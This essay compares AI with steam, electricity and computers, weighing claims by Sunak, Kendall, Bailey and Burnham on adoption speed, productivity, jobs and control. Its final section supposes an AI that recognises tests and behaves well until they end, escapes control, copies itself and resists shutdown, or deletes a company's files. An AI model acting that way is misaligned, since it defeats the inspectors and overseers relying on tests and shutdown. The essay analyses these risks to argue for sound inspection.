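At the Royal Society in October 2023, Sunak presented AI as equal to its precedents, although a few months earlier he had told London Tech Week that technology could surpass the industrial revolution. He returned to the stronger claim in May 2024 in *PM speech on security* (Sunak, 2024), given at the think tank Policy Exchange, where he described progress that could "surpass the industrial revolution in speed and breadth". In the next sentence he made the weaker claim that technologies like AI would do for this century what steam and electricity did for the nineteenth.

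He also gave a number this time: "Credible estimates suggest AI alone could double our productivity in the next decade." As worded, this refers to the level of productivity, not its growth rate, and The Spectator read it that way too in *Britain should embrace the AI revolution* (2024). Doubling the level in ten years would take growth of about 7.2% a year, whereas British output per hour grew by 0.6% a year in the 2010s. It would match the industrial revolution's gain in about a tenth of the time. Sunak didn't name the estimates, and none of the ten-year forecasts that the White House economists collected comes near a doubling. He may have meant the growth rate, but doubling that from 0.6% to 1.2% would leave productivity only about 6% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be.

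By 2026 Sunak was citing AI's speed and breadth as reasons to worry. In *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), an interview for The House magazine, he said that "over time" new technologies had always worked out and new jobs had appeared. He thought AI might break this pattern by destroying jobs before new ones arrived, and by disrupting so many kinds of work at once that people who lost a job would have nowhere else to find work. He called "this time it's different" some of the most dangerous words in English, but thought the possibility was "certainly not so implausible that a leader should just assume the best". He also wished he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming" as prime minister.

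Sunak now has a stake in how people see AI. He took paid posts as a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, according to two *Advice Letters* (2025) from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised former ministers on new jobs. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic* reported that he told the committee his Microsoft salary would go to his charity. His belief that AI will be transformative is older than either job, and a warning about job losses doesn't obviously help sell AI. But he told Elliott in the same interview that the bigger risk was that Britain would not embrace AI "wholeheartedly" and as quickly as other countries, advice that better fits his employers' interests.

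To show how fast AI is moving, Sunak said that electricity took about 70 years to reach 100 million users, the telephone 50, the personal computer 15, the internet seven and ChatGPT two months. These figures exaggerate the difference. Households had to wait for a power station and a cable and then pay for wiring before they could use electricity, while ChatGPT was a free website for people who already had the internet. The two-month figure also comes from an early estimate of how many people used the site at least once in a month, a much lower standard than living in a wired house.

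The target of 100 million is also unfair to old technologies. The United States had only about 50 million people in 1880, so electricity could have reached every home in the country without reaching 100 million people. The choice of starting dates also affects the comparison. Sunak counts ChatGPT's time from the release of a finished product, although OpenAI had been selling access to the model family behind it since 2021. His seven years for the internet must start around 1990, not in 1969, when engineers connected the first computers of its forerunner.

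Use at work is a better test of how fast a technology is spreading, because it is more closely tied to productivity. Barr cites a 2024 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis which found that generative AI had spread through American workplaces about as fast as the personal computer did in the 1980s. By Sunak's figures, ChatGPT spread 90 times as fast as the personal computer.

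## Where the views part on speed, jobs and control

### Speed

AI is spreading quickly if measured by how many people have used it. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Electricity took over 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households, and the personal computer took 20 years to spread from its first buyers to most homes. Anthropic has an interest in showing that AI is spreading quickly, but the comparison with the internet comes from outside economists.

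The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3% said yes in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, put the share at about 41% for firms with 250 or more employees and 21–24% for those with fewer than 50. Older figures aren't comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Future figures may not be comparable either, since an executive order has made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence" instead.

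Workers are ahead of their employers in using AI. Appel and colleagues cite Gallup figures in which 40% of American employees said in 2025 that they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023.

These measures count a firm as a user even if one person asked a chatbot only one question, whereas David's figures for electricity measured the share of factories' mechanical power that came from electric motors. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much firms use AI. It reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey found that 69% of the firms used AI, far above the Census figure, though the questions and the mix of firms differ. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, they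 would gain 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, or about 4%. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years.

Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*, from another set of Census questions, that 64% of American firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it, and only 15% had built new workflows. These firms are in much the same position as the factory owners who kept their old shafts and belts and got little from electric motors.

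The national statistics can currently be read either way. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Britain's output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with average growth of 1.3% a year in 2009–2019 on the same new method. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) cites a Financial Times suggestion that AI may explain part of the country's stronger economic growth. The industries that contributed most included information and communication and professional services, where AI should have an early effect.

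But about half of that 2.5% came in a single quarter, and about a fifth came from people working fewer hours. The series is also volatile: annual growth had been 4.1% a year earlier and then 1.5–1.7% for three quarters. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles also put output per hour 8.8% above its 2019 level, which is growth of about 1.2% a year, slightly slower than in the decade before. It is too early to call Britain's one good year a trend.

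American output per hour rose 2.1% over the same year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it reports one quarter's growth as an annual rate. The actual rise in those three months was about 0.9%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve accept that American productivity growth has picked up in recent years. They think most of the pickup predates generative AI, whose own effect looks small so far, but they consider large and lasting effects likely eventually.

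The information sector may be an exception. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the overall economy. But the sector includes software companies, and Carollo and colleagues found that AI developers already produce a noticeable share of the software industry's output, so some of the gain may come from selling AI rather than using it.

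Total economic growth is a poor guide for a similar reason. Building data centres makes a country's economy larger that year, even if nobody ever does anything useful with them. Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, reports the view of the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, that investment in AI is raising demand and prices now, while the productivity gains that could lower prices may come later.

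A comparison between industries would be much more informative. If growth in output per hour rose in industries that use AI heavily but don't sell it, such as law and insurance, and stayed higher for several years, while industries that hardly use AI saw no change, AI would be the likely cause. If this happened by about 2035, AI would have taken half as long as computers did. The Office for National Statistics plans to publish industry figures using its new method in the spring. A forecast that can be checked sooner comes from the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, who expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years. That is nearly 0.5 percentage points a year, more than twice what the OBR expects AI to add to British growth by the medium term.

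British politicians have used the precedents to argue for adopting AI quickly. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, argued in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026) that the countries that gained most from past general-purpose technologies were those that adopted them "the broadest and the deepest", not just those that invented them. She wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7. Sunak's warning this year that Britain might embrace AI more slowly than other countries rests on a similar idea.

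Computers are a good example for those who think adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. The British tea-shop company J. Lyons ran the first computer for routine business work in 1951, but America had the productivity boom of the late 1990s. The "deepest" half of Kendall's phrase is harder to achieve, though. A country could adopt AI fastest even if its firms only consulted a chatbot once a fortnight and changed nothing else. Inventing technology also has benefits. By November, in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), Kendall was asking for much more money for British AI companies, partly because they would give Britain more influence over how the technology develops.

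### Jobs

Pessimists about jobs usually have in mind Engels' pause, the early decades of the industrial revolution when output per worker rose but real wages stagnated. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, illustrates it with the weavers. The spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, made yarn cheap, so people bought more cloth and weavers' wages rose. Then manufacturers mechanised weaving as well. By the time Friedrich Engels described Manchester in the 1840s, the remaining hand-loom weavers were working 18-hour days for collapsing wages. The economic historian Robert Allen later found the same pattern in national data, with wages catching up with productivity only after the middle of the century.

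Someone could have spent a whole working life in the pause. The weavers' story also suggests that a boom in a trade is poor evidence that the trade is safe. Machines first took over spinning, the step before weaving, which made weavers more valuable, and then took over weaving too. A programmer whose output has doubled with AI could be in either stage.

Harm to one trade can also come well before the economy gains. Crafts estimates that steam had barely raised British productivity by 1830, when weavers were already struggling. So AI's small effect on productivity today doesn't rule out that some people are losing work to it.

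Electrification went better for workers than the industrial revolution, a contrast Bailey drew in his Sheffield speech. During the industrial revolution, the wages of traditional skilled workers fell and factories took on unskilled labour, including children. After electrification, mass production raised demand for skilled workers and lifted real wages more quickly, and income inequality fell. While computers spread, unemployment was fairly low by historical standards, and labour's share of national income held roughly steady in Britain but fell in America.

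Bailey used a framework from Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo to explain why the results differ so much. In this framework, automation affects employment through four channels, which can all operate at once.

| Channel | Bailey's example | Effect on demand for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement: AI does a task more cheaply than people | Chatbots replace customer service agents | Falls |
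| Reinstatement: AI creates new tasks that need people | Firms hire data scientists | Rises |
| Productivity: costs fall and output expands, with people still doing part of the work | Doctors analyse scans faster and treat more patients | Rises if output grows enough |
| Shift towards profits: AI mostly replaces labour | Firms need skilled people to manage AI systems | Can fall overall but rise for some skills |

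Whether higher productivity adds jobs depends on how much more people want when something gets cheaper. If AI halves the time a doctor spends on each scan, a hospital that does the same number of scans needs half as many doctor hours. It needs extra doctors only if it does more than twice as many scans. Such growth is plausible where patients are waiting for scans, but less plausible for payroll work, since a company has only so many staff to pay.

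In the past, reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, did the most to offset displacement. Engineers, telephone operators and software designers had jobs that earlier generations couldn't have imagined. Kishtainy explains that displacement was stronger early in the industrial revolution and reinstatement was stronger in the twentieth century. But reinstatement helps only if people are better than machines at the new tasks. Unlike a power loom, which couldn't learn to repair other looms, an AI model might learn a new task about as soon as people invent it.

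Kishtainy answers that much of the economy is physical, so AI would have to learn to cut hair and soothe toddlers before it could take over completely. The economist William Nordhaus tested the conditions for such a takeover and found most of them far from being met. This is a reasonable argument against the end of all work, but it is less reassuring for accountants, who would have to retrain for physical work. Nordhaus also devised his tests before ChatGPT existed.

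Bailey took the middle position in a BBC interview in December 2025. Besley (2025), in *UK needs to be prepared for displacement of jobs due to AI*, quotes him as saying that the industrial revolution "didn't cause mass unemployment, but it did displace people from jobs". He guessed that AI would have a similar effect. He thought training would make it much easier to find work, but wanted to monitor the "pipeline of people" coming into professions. In Sheffield five months later, he put less weight on the precedent, saying that history "isn't a great help here" and that AI might affect skilled and entry-level jobs more than earlier technologies had.

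Very few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census survey that Tabarrok describes, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no change in total employment from AI over six months, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These results had barely changed in two years. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks from employees, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" did rise, from 2.4% to 7.1%. But only about a fifth of all firms use AI, and AI had taken over tasks at only about a tenth of those, so the 7.1% is roughly one American firm in 700.

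A survey of total employment can easily miss what worries Bailey, because a firm that stops hiring graduates but keeps its older staff for longer can truthfully report no change. Carollo and colleagues found evidence of some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, with most of the transition probably still to come. A plausible reason for juniors to suffer first is that they do the simpler tasks while they learn, and AI is often good at those. Any one firm can save money by leaving the training to its competitors, but if they all do so, there will be too few experienced people in ten years.

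The government has put £20 million into an Early Careers Jobs Alliance of unions and businesses, which Kendall announced in June. The alliance will study how entry-level work is changing and how employers could redesign it. Kendall said only one in ten young people believed society would share the benefits of AI fairly.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. The executives' forecast is probably better because they make the hiring decisions. Still, a 0.7% cut over three years is small compared with normal staff turnover, and firms could make most of it without dismissing anyone.

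Pay is a better test than the unemployment rate of whether AI is repeating Engels' pause, because the weavers mostly had work but were badly paid. If output per hour grows faster for five or ten years and the typical worker's real pay doesn't, that would look like the 1820s. If pay keeps up, it would look more like electrification. For entry-level work, researchers can compare people in their early twenties with older colleagues in the same occupation, and with people their own age in jobs that AI hardly affects. They will need to track these groups through a recession and a recovery, since firms cut junior hiring when business is bad, with or without AI.

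### Control

Societies have a good record of making dangerous machines safer, which is the best reason to think the old comparison is of some use on loss of control. Steam boilers used to explode and kill people nearby. In 1854, manufacturers in Manchester founded an association to inspect boilers and prevent explosions. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 then made owners report each explosion and allowed the Board of Trade to investigate the cause. Electricity got its rules sooner, as British engineers published their first wiring rules, to prevent fires, also in 1882, when public power stations had only just opened.

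Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, wants some of the same things for AI. On 30 November 2026 he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails he wants countries to agree on. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should be kept out of the hands of bad actors. Victorian engineers and officials used two of these measures for boilers, reporting incidents and letting outsiders check.

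Kendall asked for much the same on the same day in *Prepare or decline*, but she doubted that British laws could deal with the worst risks, since the most powerful models are American and Chinese. She pointed out that an AI system capable of killing people in Britain could do so from another country, a problem that boiler inspectors did not face.

The argument against the comparison starts from the possibility that AI, unlike earlier machines, could pursue objectives of its own. In his Sheffield speech, Bailey said that people assume machines have no objectives of their own and are only a means to ours. He then described AI that learns by trial and error, and asked whether it would still pursue our objectives or move on in ways that might not fit our intentions. He left that question for another evening, but it matters a great deal for inspection. An inspector can test a boiler by pumping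 in water at more than its working pressure, and the boiler will behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. An AI model can sometimes recognise a test, and if it were pursuing a goal that its developers would want to correct, it would have a reason to behave well until the test was over.

An AI accident could also be harder to recover from and learn from. A boiler explosion was terrible for one factory or ship, but Victorian engineers could study the wreckage, and they learned from thousands of explosions. Power grid failures can spread much further. A fault in Ohio in 2003 led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in America and Canada, though engineers restored most of the power within days. An AI system that escaped human control could run as many copies in many places and, unlike a power grid, might resist attempts to shut it down. In the worst case that Sunak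 described, humanity would lose control of AI completely, and nobody would be able to use what the accident had taught them.

These objections apply mainly to that worst case. Inspection and incident reports could still work well for a faulty medical system or an agent that deletes a company's files, and developers would learn something from those failures about the bigger ones. However, steam is a poor guide to how much time there is to act, since more than a century passed between Watt's patent and the Boiler Explosions Act.

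Burnham sounds much more worried than Sunak did. In 2023 Sunak described losing control of AI as a risk in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and added that some experts thought it would never happen. Burnham said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction and people might be unable to control how it did so. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and the AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks. Neither prime minister gave a probability, so it is hard to say how far the official estimate has moved. Their policies differ less than their language. Burnham, like Sunak, is relying on international agreement, government testing and the companies' cooperation. He has put another £500 million into AI testing and cyber defence, while Sunak began with a £100 million taskforce.

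A few more years without a disaster wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect most years to pass without one. Inspectors' success at predicting how models behave would be better evidence. Before each model's release, they could publish how they expect it to act when it could break its instructions or avoid being switched off, then compare that with what it does in use. If the predictions stay accurate as models become more capable, people can inspect AI much as they inspect boilers. If models keep passing the tests and then misbehaving in ways nobody predicted, such inspection isn't enough, and the history of steam and electricity offers no replacement.
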